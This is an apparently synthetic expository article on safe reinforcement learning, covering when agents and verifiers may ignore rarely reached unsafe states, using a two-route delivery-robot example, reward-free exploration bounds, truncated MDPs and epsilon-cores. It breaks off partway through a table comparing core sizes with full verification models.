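# Ignoring low-probability unsafe states in safe reinforcement learning, and when doing so is justified

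## What it means to ignore a rare unsafe state

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Safe reinforcement learning deals with agents that can do damage, either while they learn or once they are in use. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define it as learning to maximise expected reward in problems where reasonable performance or respect for safety constraints also matters. In much of the work in this field and the neighbouring field of planning, designers leave sufficiently unlikely events out of their calculations. This is often harmless, and designers can sometimes prove that it is. Whether it does harm depends on how bad the omitted events would have been and what number the designer uses in their place.

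The usual model of an agent's surroundings is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a number S of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, transition probabilities and rewards. The transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state. They depend only on the present state and the action the agent takes there, so the path that led to the state makes no difference. A policy is a rule that says which action the agent takes in each state, possibly with some randomness. One run lasts H steps, and H is the horizon. The sum of the rewards over a run is the return. Because luck enters at every step, the same policy earns different returns in different runs, and the value of the policy is the average:

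$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h(s_h, a_h) \;\Big|\; s_1 = s\right]$$

Here π is the policy, s is the starting state, $r_h(s_h, a_h)$ is the reward at step h for taking action $a_h$ in state $s_h$, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over all runs under π. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) use this form in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* and keep every reward between 0 and 1. This convention is harmless for most purposes, but it means that no single step can have a very bad reward.

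An unsafe state is one the designer wants the agent never to enter. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, give the example of a chemical plant that may explode once temperature or pressure passes some limit. An unsafe state is catastrophic if the loss there is very large or irreversible. The reaching probability of a state is the chance that a run enters it, which depends on the policy. Geibel and Wysotzki measure it under one named policy, so it can be tiny just because that policy avoids the state. Jin and colleagues measure it under whichever policy makes the state most likely, so a small value means that no policy has much chance of reaching the state.

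### The two-route example

Suppose a delivery robot can take either of two routes. Route A always returns 1.00. Route B is a little quicker and usually returns 1.01, but with probability one in a million the robot ends in a catastrophic state and the return is −C. C is the severity of the catastrophe on the same scale as the rewards, so a C of 10,000 cancels the returns from ten thousand runs on Route A. The reaching probability of the catastrophic state is zero under the policy "take A" and one in a million under "take B", and no other policy makes it higher.

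The value of route B is

$$1.01 \times 0.999999 - C \times 0.000001$$

which equals 1.00 when C is 9,998.99. So B is the better route while C is below about 9,999, and A is better above that. If C is 1,000, route B is worth about 1.009. If C is a million, it is worth about 0.01, a hundredth of what A brings in.

Now suppose an evaluator drops every outcome less likely than one in 100,000. The catastrophe disappears from the sum, route B comes out at 1.01, and the evaluator picks B. Because C is no longer in the comparison, the evaluator makes the same choice whether the robot would dent a bumper or burn down a town. With the catastrophe included, B is better only if C is below roughly the extra gain (0.01) divided by the chance of disaster. That test uses both probability and severity, while a threshold on probability alone leaves out severity.

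### Why anyone leaves rare states out

The most practical reason for ignoring rare states is that there are too many states. An agent that learns from experience has to visit a state to find out what happens there. If even the best policy for reaching a state gets there only once in a million runs, the agent needs about a million runs to see it once. Jin and colleagues accept that an agent with a limited budget can hope to visit only the states that some policy reaches reasonably often.

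Even with a complete model, the designer faces a similar limit in computation. *Of Cores* (Křetínský and Meggendorfer, 2019) reports that exact solution by linear programming is not very usable beyond a few thousand states, and that the standard iterative method runs out of time or memory beyond a few million. Its example is an aeroplane flight with a $10^{-10}$ chance that cosmic radiation flips bits in the flight computer in a hazardous way. The recovery procedure covers many states, but the analyst can skip all of them by assuming that every such flight crashes, which changes the estimated chance of a safe arrival by at most $10^{-10}$.

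The opposite extreme is to rank policies by the worst thing that can happen, however improbable it is. Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed algorithms for this worst-case criterion. A worst-case planner would reject route B even if C were only 1 and the chance were one in a trillion. García and Fernández consider the criterion too restrictive in general, because it gives full weight to severe events that may never occur. They cite Gaskett's 2003 tests in a simulated world with a cliff, where a worst-case learner showed a pessimism that could do more harm than good.

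Another reason comes from decision theory. If an agent multiplies every payoff by its probability, a tiny chance of a vast payoff can determine everything it does. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem in a 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*, because he was concerned that an AI would act on the calculation where a person would dismiss it. In Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009), an unarmed mugger promises Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for a wallet worth one happy day. Pascal puts the chance of delivery at one in 10 quadrillion, calculates an expected surplus of about 99 days, and hands over the wallet.

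Ignoring tiny probabilities is an old answer to puzzles of this kind. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, traces it to the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who held that very improbable cases should count for nothing, whatever their payoff. Buffon set the threshold at one in 10,000, which he took to be the chance that a 56-year-old man dies within a day. Condorcet set it at one in 144,768, and the philosopher Bradley Monton, writing in 2019, at about one in 2 quadrillion. Buffon and Condorcet would have ignored the catastrophe on route B, but Monton would not. None of them tied the threshold to the size of the loss, which determines the answer in the example.

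### What a threshold can apply to

"Too unlikely to matter" can refer to quite different objects, and a guarantee about one of them does not carry over to the rest.

- A single state. Jin and colleagues set aside any state that no policy reaches with probability at least δ, the exclusion threshold. In one of their illustrations δ is $10^{-5}$ and the best policy reaches a certain state with probability $10^{-6}$, so that state is out. These happen to be the numbers of route B.
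- The total chance of harm. Geibel and Wysotzki put a limit on the probability that a run ends in any unsafe state whatever. The difference can be large. A thousand separate unsafe endings at one in a million each would all pass under a per-state threshold of one in 100,000, yet together they make a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster.
- The tail of the returns. Here the evaluator looks only at how bad the return is, whichever state produced it. García and Fernández describe a criterion, also from Heger, that works like the worst-case one but ignores bad returns with a total probability below some level α. With α at one in 100,000, the worst return on route B that still counts is 1.01.
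- A hypothesis about the environment. The research organisation Rethink Priorities, in *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*, separates low objective chances from low credences, meaning degrees of belief about how the world really is.

Chances and credences are easy to confuse because both are expressed as a single number. Suppose route B crosses a bridge with a "one in a million" probability of collapse. This could mean that the bridge fails at random once in a million crossings. It could also mean that the designer is nearly sure the bridge is sound, but gives a one-in-a-million credence to its being so weak that it would collapse under any robot. The expected return for a single run is the same either way. However, one safe crossing rules out the weak bridge, while the chance of a random failure stays the same.

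### Dropping, assuming the worst, capping

Once the designer has decided what to exclude, some value still has to stand in for it.

Dropping gives the excluded part no weight. In the simplest version that Kosonen discusses, the evaluator assumes that no outcome below the threshold will occur, rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one, and takes the average. If a third route were identical to B except for a fence around the hazard, dropping would value both at 1.01, so the evaluator would have no reason to prefer the fenced route even if the fence were free. Kosonen makes the same objection using a free lottery with a negligible chance of paying $1,000,000, which dropping values the same as no lottery. Negligible outcomes can be used to break ties, but then the evaluator prefers the fenced route only if the fence is free. Kosonen also finds more complicated cases in which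 the repaired rule still fails to prefer an option that is never worse and sometimes better.

Assuming the worst means treating the excluded part as if it ended as badly as anything can, as the analyst did with the bit flips. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes a learning agent built on a related idea. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's beliefs allow for a large negative reward, −L. After a long stretch of high rewards, the agent becomes averse to novel schemes that might plausibly lead to −L. The added −L matters because, if the scale stopped at 0, the excluded millionth of route B would count as 0 at worst. Route B would still be worth about 1.01, and assuming the worst would lead to choosing it, just as dropping does.

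Capping replaces the excluded value with a less extreme one. A designer can fix the cap in advance, for instance by counting no loss as larger than 100,000. The 2015 forum post *Anti-Pascaline agent* derives the cap from a probability ε. For each policy, the agent finds the level below which the outcome falls with probability at most ε, and counts anything worse as if it were at that level. It caps the best outcomes in the same way. With ε at one in 100,000, the floor for route B is 1.01, so this kind of cap removes the catastrophe from the calculation entirely, as dropping does. The following values for route B show how a fixed cap differs (route A is always worth 1.00).

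| Treatment of the catastrophe | C = 1,000 | C = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Full expectation, nothing excluded | 1.009, take B | 0.010, take A |
| Dropping | 1.010, take B | 1.010, take B |
| Assuming the worst, with −1,000,000 as the worst value | 0.010, take A | 0.010, take A |
| Capping losses at 1,000 | 1.009, take B | 1.009, take B |
| Capping losses at 100,000 | 1.009, take B | 0.910, take A |

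Assuming the worst is right when C is a million. When C is 1,000, it is needlessly strict and loses 0.009 per run. Dropping the unsafe state when C is a million loses 0.99 per run on average, about a hundred times as much. The cap of 100,000 leads to the right route in both cases, but only because it is above the break-even point of 9,999. If the chance of disaster were one in a billion, the break-even point would be near ten million, and with the same cap the robot would take route B however large C was.

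### Rare gains and rare losses

Most of the philosophical case for ignoring small probabilities comes from examples about gains, and it does not transfer easily to losses. Suppose the mirror image of route B returns 0.99, except for a one-in-a-million chance of a jackpot. An agent that ignores the jackpot stays on route A, so it becomes more cautious and gives up only a prize it would almost certainly never have received. Ignoring the catastrophe on route B makes the agent less cautious and exposes it to C.

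*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* uses a game to show the problem with ignoring small probabilities. Suppose a friend treats any probability of one in 20 or less as zero. You offer to roll a twenty-sided die. On 1 to 19 you pay the friend a penny, and on 20 the friend pays you an enormous sum. The friend's rule implies that they can't lose, so they keep playing until they are ruined. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because you can always use a die with more sides. A reader's comment on *Anti-Pascaline agent* gives the example of a self-driving car that ignores risks below one in 10,000. The car would often overtake into the oncoming lane, and after about ten thousand of these manoeuvres there would be a horrific accident.

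One remedy is to use two thresholds. *Anti-Pascaline agent* notes that ε need not be the same at both ends, so a designer could ignore gains with a probability below one in 100,000 and still count much rarer losses. The resulting agent would refuse Bostrom's mugger and also avoid route B when C is large. It would pass up some good long shots too, but some drawback of this kind seems unavoidable. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of uncertain prospects that keeps preferences transitive (if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then X is better than Z) must be either reckless or timid. A reckless agent risks arbitrarily great gains at arbitrarily long odds for an enormous prize, and a timid one passes up arbitrarily great gains to prevent a tiny increase in risk. Timidity is probably the more acceptable of the two in a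 machine that can cause a catastrophe.

An agent with two thresholds can still be mugged, however. In Yudkowsky's original version, the mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people unless the agent hands over five dollars. This is a rare loss, so an agent that counts every rare loss will pay. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) describes an AI giving in to a threat it considers only $10^{-12}$ likely. A loss threshold of one in a billion would screen out that threat, but also the bit flips on the aeroplane, which have a probability of $10^{-10}$ and a known physical cause. A threshold between the two probabilities would separate them, but only because the threat happens to be less likely than the bit flips in this case.

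## States that no policy is likely to reach

The per-state threshold δ comes from research on how an agent can explore before it has a reward function. In the set-up of Jin and colleagues, the agent first makes a number of runs through its environment without seeing any rewards. It then receives a reward function and must compute a near-optimal policy from the data it already has, without exploring further. The same data must work for any number of reward functions, even ones that an adversary designs. The practical motive is that engineers often adjust a reward function by trial and error until the agent behaves as they want, and exploring again after every adjustment would be wasteful.

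A method of this kind can't collect enough data about states that the agent can hardly ever reach. Jin and colleagues prove that the method doesn't need that data. Their proof is a clear and general justification for ignoring such states, but it assumes that every reward lies between 0 and 1. If an ignored state can bring a catastrophic loss, the same argument still works, but only if the probability threshold for ignoring a state is far lower.

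### Significant and insignificant states

Jin and colleagues call a state s at step h δ-significant if

$$\max_{\pi} P_h^{\pi}(s) \ge \delta$$

where $P_h^{\pi}(s)$ is the probability that a run under policy π is in state s at step h. The maximum covers every possible policy, including one that does nothing except try to get to s. The definition applies to a state at a particular step, so the same state can be insignificant at step 2 and significant at step 9, simply because the agent needs time to get there. With S states and H steps, there are SH such pairs.

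In the paper's five-state example, $s_2$ is insignificant at the threshold δ = $10^{-5}$ but would be significant at δ = $10^{-7}$. Another state, $s_4$, is insignificant at any threshold because no action leads to it. The classification depends only on the transition probabilities. It can't account for how good or bad $s_2$ is because there are no rewards at this stage.

### How the agent explores

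The algorithm has four stages.

1. For each state s and step h, the agent invents a reward function that pays 1 for being in s at step h and 0 for everything else. The value of a policy under this reward is exactly the probability that it reaches s at step h, so learning to earn the reward means learning to get there. The agent practises for $N_0$ runs with an existing learning algorithm called EULER and keeps all the policies it used.
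2. In each of these policies, the agent replaces the choice of action in s at step h with a random one, so that it will try every action there.
3. The agent pools the policies for all SH pairs. It then collects its data by repeatedly picking a policy from the pool at random and running it.
4. It estimates the transition probabilities by counting what happened. When the real reward function arrives, it passes the estimated model to any standard planning method.

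If $N_0$ is large enough, the policies that the agent learned for a significant pair reach it, on average, at least half as often as the best possible policy would. Choosing among A actions at random reduces this bound by a factor of A, and mixing the policies for SH different targets reduces it by a further factor of SH. Each action in each significant state therefore appears in the data with at least 1/(2SAH) of the highest probability that any policy could achieve. With 100 states, 10 steps and 4 actions, this fraction is 1/8,000.

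The agent tries to reach every state, without sorting them into significant and insignificant ones, and δ determines how long it tries. Apart from logarithmic factors, $N_0$ has to be at least proportional to $S^2AH^4/\delta$. Jin and colleagues give no guarantee for the insignificant states, where the agent's estimates may rest on a few visits or none and can be completely wrong.

### Where the error bound comes from

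To see why wrong estimates do so little damage, take any policy π and compare its true value with its value in the estimated model. The two differ because, at each step, the model may mispredict where the agent goes next. Adding up these mispredictions gives

$$\left|\hat V^{\pi} - V^{\pi}\right| \;\le\; \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left|\,(\hat P_h - P_h)\,\hat V^{\pi}_{h+1}(s_h, a_h)\right|$$

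Hats mark the estimated model. $\hat V^{\pi}_{h+1}$ is the reward still to come after step h according to that model, and $(\hat P_h - P_h)\hat V^{\pi}_{h+1}$ is the difference between its average under the estimated transition probabilities and its average under the true ones. The contribution of the insignificant states to this sum is easy to bound:

1. The reward still to come lies between 0 and H, because at most H steps remain and none pays more than 1. Two averages of such a quantity differ by at most H, however bad the estimates are.
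2. Any policy is in a given insignificant state at step h with probability less than δ. There are at most S of these states, so the probability of being in any of them at step h is at most Sδ.
3. The error from one step is therefore at most HSδ, and the error from all H steps is at most $SH^2\delta$.

There are at most SH ignored pairs, the agent enters each with probability below δ, and each can change the return by at most H.

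Jin and colleagues set δ = ε/(2SH²), which makes this error at most ε/2. They reserve the other ε/2 for estimation error in the significant states, which the agent can reduce by collecting more data. The number of data-collecting runs has to grow roughly as $H^5S^2A/\epsilon^2$. With high probability, the estimated value of every policy under every reward function is then within ε of its true value. The final policy's value is within 3ε of the best policy's, because the agent may be off by ε in estimating the best policy's value, by ε in estimating its own policy's value, and by another ε in planning.

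The error reaches the bound only if a single policy enters nearly all the SH pairs with probability just under δ and the model is as wrong as possible about each of them. A policy that heads for one rare state usually moves away from others, so the real error is probably much smaller in most environments.

### Adding a catastrophic loss

Now suppose that an ignored state carries a loss of C, which the agent can suffer once in a run. The reward still to come now lies between −C and H, so the largest possible mistake in the first step of the argument is H + C instead of H. The rest of the argument is unchanged, and the error from the ignored states is at most

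$$SH\delta\,(H + C)$$

To keep this below ε/2, the designer needs δ = ε/(2SH(H + C)). When C is much larger than H, δ is close to ε/(2SHC), so a loss ten times as large requires a threshold about a tenth as large. The table shows this effect for S = 100, H = 10 and ε = 0.1.

| Severity C | Threshold δ that keeps the error below ε/2 | Average number of runs to see a state at that threshold once | Error bound if δ stays at 5 in a million |
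|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 in a million | 200,000 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | about 5 in 100 million | about 20 million | about 5 |
| 1,000,000 | about 5 in 100 billion | about 20 billion | about 5,000 |

The highest possible return in this environment is 10, so a guarantee that the error is below 5,000 is useless. The catastrophe on route B has a reaching probability of one in a million, so the threshold in the first row would exclude it, though the threshold in the last row would not. If C is a million, excluding it hides an average loss of 1 per run, ten times the error that the designer meant to allow.

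Part of this steep fall comes from the worst-case bound, but the threshold really does have to shrink as C grows. A catastrophic state that the agent enters with probability p reduces the expected return by pC, so even if there is only one such state, ignoring it is safe only when p is below about ε/C, or one in ten million for a C of a million. The remaining factor of 2SH appears because the designer doesn't know how many of the ignored pairs are catastrophic. A designer who knew which ones were could use a very low threshold just for those states and the states that lead to them. In reward-free exploration, however, the reward function is supplied only after the agent has stopped exploring, so the threshold has to suit the worst possible one.

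The lower threshold also requires more practice runs. Their number, $N_0$, grows as 1/δ, so it is 100,000 times larger in the last row of the table than in the first. The significant states need more data too, because a tiny error in the estimated chance of moving from an ordinary state to a catastrophic one now matters a great deal. In the same proof, the amount of data needed grows with the square of the range of possible future rewards. That range rises from 10 to about a million, which multiplies the data by about ten billion.

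Jin and colleagues describe their assumption about rewards as "for normalization", but rescaling the rewards so that everything from −C to 1 fits between 0 and 1 does not avoid this problem, because it shrinks ε by the same factor. An error of 0.1 on the original scale becomes about one ten-millionth on the new one, and the formula ε/(2SH²) then gives a threshold of about 5 in a trillion. This is even lower than before, because the formula now allows for a loss of C at every step. The usual justification for ignoring unlikely states therefore depends on rewards being bounded and on the bound being small compared with the error that the designer can accept.

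### Removing the states from the model

Jin and colleagues leave the insignificant states in the model with whatever estimates the agent happens to have. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *List Replicable Reinforcement Learning*, take them out. Their algorithm estimates the highest probability with which any policy can reach each state at each step. If this is no higher than a threshold r, the algorithm changes the model so that every action in that state leads to an extra state where the agent stays and earns nothing more. The result is called a truncated MDP. Writing M for the original and $M^r$ for the truncated version, they prove that for every policy

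$$0 \;\le\; V_M^{\pi} - V_{M^r}^{\pi} \;\le\; SH^2 r$$

The right-hand side is the same bound as before. The left-hand side means that truncation never overestimates a policy's value. Rewards are never negative, and truncation replaces whatever the agent would have earned from the removed state onwards with 0, the lowest possible total. Zhang and colleagues use this to show that their final policy is good, since its real value can't be lower than its value in the truncated model.

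If a removed state carries a loss of C, 0 is no longer the worst value. Truncation replaces −C with 0, so the left-hand inequality fails, and a policy's true value can be up to SHrC lower than its value in the truncated model. The planner may then choose a policy because it passes close to a hazard that is no longer in the model.

Truncation can also remove states that are not especially rare. Zhang and colleagues' main algorithm works through the steps in order and counts only the runs that have not yet entered a removed state. Suppose that under one policy a robot can develop any of 90 minor faults at step 3, each with a probability just below the removal threshold r, and that they all lead to the same fire at step 4. The probability of the fire is almost 90 times r. But the algorithm has already removed all 90 faults, so the fire has a reaching probability of zero in the truncated model,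 and the algorithm removes it too. The bound on the value error still holds because it allows for up to S removed states at each step, but the true probability of a removed state can be higher than r.

### States close to the threshold

The agent has to estimate reaching probabilities from data, so sampling noise may put a state near the threshold just above it in one training run and just below it in another. The agent then plans with a different model in each run and may end up with different policies. Zhang and colleagues want to limit this variation. They call an algorithm list replicable if, with high probability, it returns a policy from a short list that depends only on the environment.

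The remedy is to draw the threshold at random from a small interval. Each state and step has a critical value, and the algorithm removes the state at that step if the threshold is above it. Noise can change which states are removed only if the threshold lands very close to a critical value, and with enough data, such thresholds make up only a small part of the interval. A higher threshold also removes everything that a lower one would, so the possible sets of removed state-step pairs are nested, and there are at most SH + 1 of them. With 100 states and 10 steps, there are at most 1,001 possible truncated models, compared with $2^{1000}$ ways of choosing which pairs to remove.

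This shortens the list of policies, but it doesn't determine whether the algorithm keeps a particular state. If a state's critical value lies in the middle of the interval, the algorithm will remove the state in about half of training runs and keep it in the rest. With rewards between 0 and 1 this hardly matters, because either choice loses little reward. For a catastrophic state, whether the planner accounts for the danger would depend on a random draw. A designer could avoid this by placing the whole interval below any probability that matters at severity C, though this would again require more exploration.

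Zhang and colleagues use the same idea for actions. Their agent takes the first action on a fixed list whose estimated value is within a certain tolerance of the highest, rather than always taking the action with the highest estimate. They tested this on a chain of eight steps with two almost equally good actions at each step. Over 500 training runs, the agent produced 168 different policies with no tolerance and 12 with a tolerance of 0.03. These results concern near-ties between actions rather than the removal of states, but in both cases the instability arises because a sharp cut-off turns small errors in the estimates into different decisions.

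### Ignoring states as a group

Hopkins, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Generative to Episodic*, set a stricter requirement than a short list. An agent trained twice with the same random numbers but fresh data should return exactly the same policy both times, except with a small probability ρ. They start from the familiar division, in which a state is "reachable" if some policy reaches it with probability at least ε/(SH²) and "ignorable" otherwise. But finding this division takes many runs, and even checking a proposed one takes at least about $S^2H/\epsilon$.

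They therefore drop the requirement that every ignored state be rare by itself and set a limit on all of them together. An ignorable state combination is a choice of a set $\mathcal{I}_h$ of states for each step, such that for some optimal policy π*

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} \Pr\left[x_h \in \mathcal{I}_h \mid \pi^*\right] \ll \frac{\epsilon}{H}$$

where $x_h$ is the state at step h. Given a nearly optimal policy, checking this takes only about H/ε runs, which is 10,000 times fewer when S is 100. To find such a combination, the agent explores a copy of the environment in which all rewards are 0 and notes the states where it left some action untried. It repeats this many times, works out how often each state ends up on the list, and uses the shared random numbers to turn these frequencies into a final decision about each state. The whole method needs about $S^2A/(\rho^2\epsilon^2)$ samples, times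 a factor that depends on H. The best earlier method needed a number that grew as $S^7A^7$.

The condition refers to only one optimal policy, so it is a weak safety guarantee on its own. A state could satisfy the condition because the optimal policy avoids it, even if other policies reach that state on every run. The exploration method of Hopkins and colleagues gives a stronger guarantee that, with high probability, the states it leaves under-explored in a single pass are hard to reach under any policy.

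They also use a more gradual rule, which incidentally takes severity into account. If the agent reaches a group of states with probability β, its actions there need only be within about ε/(βH) of the best, ignoring a logarithmic factor. With ε = 0.1, H = 10 and β at one in a million, the permitted error is about 10,000. If the return can't exceed 10, an error of 10,000 permits any action, so the agent may ignore the states completely. If large losses are possible, the same rule would let the agent ignore a loss of 1,000 in those states, but not a loss of a million.

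In *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, Ridel and Cohen (2026) have the agent learn a single exploration policy. A combination of state, action and step counts as significant if this policy reaches it with probability above a cut-off ω, and the rest are ignored. They prove that under any policy, the probabilities of all the ignored combinations add up to at most about ε/H, so the exploration policy doesn't neglect places that other policies visit often. To achieve this, they give the agent an artificial reward of 1/(c + n) for each visit, where n is the number of earlier visits to that combination and c is a constant. The reward falls with every visit, which draws the agent towards combinations it has visited less.

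The gain is mainly in the number of runs needed. Jin and colleagues need on the order of $H^5S^2A/\epsilon^2 + H^7S^4A/\epsilon$ runs, because they train separately for each of the $SH$ targets. Ridel and Cohen train once and need about $H^3S^2A/\epsilon^2 + H^4S^2A/\epsilon$. With $S = 100$ states and $H = 10$ steps, the first term is 100 times smaller and the second ten million times smaller, ignoring constants and logarithms. Ridel and Cohen also prove that no method can improve on the first term by more than logarithmic factors.

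A limit on the total probability is easier to use for safety than a threshold on each state, because the designer can multiply it by the severity. The ε-cores of Křetínský and Meggendorfer also limit a total. For ε = 0.1 and H = 10, the limit of ε/H is one in a hundred, which is acceptable when the worst outcome is a lost return of 10. With a C of a million, the limit would have to be about ε/(H + C), or one in ten million. This limit doesn't depend on the number of states, but the agent's exploration time does, because it grows as 1/ω, and ω has to be lower than the limit by a factor of roughly SAH. Exploration time therefore still grows in proportion to C.

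### States beyond the horizon

All these results consider only the first H steps. *A Provably Efficient Sample Collection Strategy for Reinforcement Learning* (Tarbouriech, Valko and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which this leaves out a state that matters. An agent starts in state x and has to reach a goal z, however long it takes. With probability 1/2 it arrives at z after H steps. Otherwise it arrives at another state, y, after H + 1 steps, and can reach z in one more step. No run visits y within the first H steps, so y is insignificant at every positive threshold. Yet half of all attempts pass through y, and an agent that has never learned what to do there may fail to reach the goal.

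The same thing can happen with losses. If y were a fire, the criterion would give it a reaching probability of zero even though it happens half the time, one step after the count stops. Lowering the threshold δ would not help. The designer would have to lengthen the horizon H, and since δ = ε/(2SH²), doubling H cuts δ to a quarter even before any allowance for C.

Tarbouriech and colleagues conclude that for tasks without a fixed horizon, the agent may need an accurate model of the whole environment. They therefore assume that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. For environments where this is false or would take too long, they replace the probability threshold with a limit L on travel time. The agent may stop collecting data about a state only if, from at least one state it could be in, even the quickest policy would take more than L steps on average to get there. A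 larger L makes the agent keep trying to reach harder states, which lengthens exploration. If the robot in the two-route example restarts after every ten steps, it will take about ten million steps on average to see the catastrophe on route B. With L set at one million, it could give up on that state, whatever the value of C.

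## Leaving a region unexplored and assuming the worst about it

An engineer who wants to verify a network protocol or an aircraft's flight computer often has a complete model of the system, in the form of an MDP, but the model is too large to analyse. Křetínský and Meggendorfer deal with this by looking for a part of the model that a run almost never leaves. They call a set of states $S_\varepsilon$ an ε-core if

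$$\max_{\pi}\, \Pr\nolimits^{\pi}\left[\text{the run ever leaves } S_\varepsilon\right] < \varepsilon$$

As with δ-significance, the maximum is over all policies, but here the probability covers all the exits together. In this section ε is a probability, whereas in the previous section it was a value error, measured in reward. The two can differ by a factor of C if a catastrophic loss is possible.

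### What a core guarantees

Let R be any set of target states. Křetínský and Meggendorfer prove that if $S_\varepsilon$ is an ε-core, then

$$0 \;\le\; \max_{\pi}\Pr\nolimits^{\pi}[\text{reach } R] \;-\; \max_{\pi}\Pr\nolimits^{\pi}[\text{reach } R \text{ without leaving } S_\varepsilon] \;<\; \varepsilon$$

Runs that reach R either stay in the core or leave it. The runs that leave have a total probability below ε under any policy, so ignoring them changes the answer by less than ε. The core doesn't depend on R, so an analyst can find it once and use it for many questions.

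Conversely, if a set is not an ε-core, it gives an answer that is wrong by ε or more for at least one target, namely the states outside the set. A single question can sometimes be answered without exploring a whole ε-core. In one of the paper's examples, one action reaches the target with probability 0.8 and otherwise ends in a dead end. The other action has a 0.3 chance of a dead end, so it reaches the target with probability at most 0.7. The analyst can conclude that the maximum probability is 0.8 without exploring the states that follow the second action.

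Ignoring everything outside the core can only lower the estimated probability of reaching R. This is cautious if R is the destination, because the true chance of arriving is at least as high as the estimate. But if R is a set of crash states, the estimate understates the chance of a crash, and the analyst has to add ε to get a safe figure.

### The flight example

In the flight example from the first section, hazardous bit flips have a probability of $10^{-10}$. With ε at one in a million, the smallest core contains everything except the bit-flip state and the recovery procedure. Suppose other faults bring down one flight in 100,000. The estimated crash probability is 0.0000100001 if the analyst assumes that every bit flip ends in a crash, and 0.0000100000 if the analyst assumes that every flip is harmless. The analyst therefore knows that the true probability lies between these values without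 examining any state of the recovery procedure.

Both estimates are good enough for most purposes, but only the first is sure not to be too low. The same holds for values. Suppose the return of a run that leaves the core lies between −C and some highest possible return G. Let $\underline{V}^{\pi}$ be the value of policy π if every such run returns −C. Then

$$\underline{V}^{\pi} \;\le\; V^{\pi} \;\le\; \underline{V}^{\pi} + \varepsilon\,(C + G)$$

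When C is much larger than G, the gap is close to εC. An analyst who assigns a value of 0 to runs that leave the region can make an error of about the same size in the other direction, overestimating the true value by up to εC.

In the delivery robot example, with ε at one in 100,000 and C at a million, a core can leave out the one-in-a-million catastrophe on route B. If the analyst then ignores it, the robot takes B. If the analyst instead assumes the worst, knowing only that the exit probability is below ε, the value of B could be as low as about −9, so the robot takes A. To show that B is better, the analyst would need a core with an exit probability below 0.01/C, or one in 100 million. Any such core must include the catastrophic state, so the analyst would have to explore that state and would discover the danger.

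The main argument for assuming the worst is that a careless choice of ε makes the agent too cautious, which the designer can correct by exploring more. If the designer drops the region instead, the same mistake exposes the agent to the catastrophe, and nothing in the calculation reveals it. However, to assume the worst, the designer has to know how bad the worst is. Křetínský and Meggendorfer need known bounds on the rewards to extend their guarantee to average reward. If the designer guesses that C is 1,000 when it is a million, a policy's value can be far below its supposed lower bound.

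Safety engineers already work this way. *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019) describes a method that builds only part of a vehicle's failure model. The method gets an upper bound on the probability of failure by counting every unexplored state as a failure of the whole system, and a lower bound by assuming that the system never fails after entering such a state. If the two bounds are too far apart, the analyst explores more of the model.

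### Finding a core

Křetínský and Meggendorfer prove that deciding whether a model has a core of a given size is NP-complete, so there is probably no fast method that always finds the smallest one. Their algorithm instead looks for a reasonably small core. For each state s, it keeps an upper bound U(s) on the probability of reaching unexplored states from s.

1. At first the core contains only the starting state, and U is 1 everywhere.
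2. The algorithm simulates a run. In each state it takes the action with the highest upper bound, then picks the next state with a weight equal to its transition probability times its own upper bound. This steers the simulation towards places that are both likely and poorly explored.
3. It adds every state on the run to the core.
4. It goes back along the run and recalculates U(s) for each state, as the average of U over the possible next states under the action that makes this average highest.
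5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until U at the starting state is below ε.

Suppose bit flips are the only fault in the flight model and the first simulated flight lands safely. Nothing follows the landing, so U is 0 there. In mid-flight, the next state is the landing with probability $1 - 10^{-10}$ and the bit flip with probability $10^{-10}$. The bit-flip state still has its initial bound of 1, so the average of U over the next states is $10^{-10}$. Once this value has propagated back to the departure, the algorithm can stop without ever having simulated a bit flip, because the bound already includes the flip's full probability.

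The simulation only determines which states the algorithm explores. The algorithm computes the bounds from the model's exact transition probabilities, so the final guarantee holds with certainty, regardless of which runs were simulated.

Loops can prevent the bounds from ever falling. If the agent can move around within a group of states forever, each state can keep a bound of 1 simply because its neighbours have a bound of 1. The algorithm therefore merges such a group, called an end component, into one state and keeps only the actions that lead out of it. If no actions lead out, it sets the merged state's bound to 0.

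The method builds on *Verification of Markov Decision Processes using Learning Algorithms* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2014), which keeps a lower and an upper bound on the probability of reaching a particular target. Unexplored states start with a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1, which are the worst and best cases. The algorithm stops when the two bounds at the starting state differ by less than the required precision.

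Brázdil and colleagues also found that rare events can slow the search. On a model called *mer*, with 26.6 million states, sampling according to the transition probabilities alone took 67 seconds, because the simulation rarely visited some states it needed. When the algorithm instead chose the states with the widest gap between their bounds, it took 2.4 seconds. Both answers were correct to the required precision, and the slower search kept running until it had covered enough of the model.

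### How small cores are in practice

Křetínský and Meggendorfer compared their cores with the full models built by PRISM, a standard verification tool. They set ε at one in a million and stopped any calculation that ran longer than 15 minutes. The last column of the table is for a core that a run is unlikely to leave in its first 100 steps.

| Model | Full model | Core | 100-step core |
|---|---|---|---|
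| *zeroconf*, devices choosing network addresses (10 probes) | 3.0 million states, 77 s | 706 states, 1 s | 1,036 states, 1 s |
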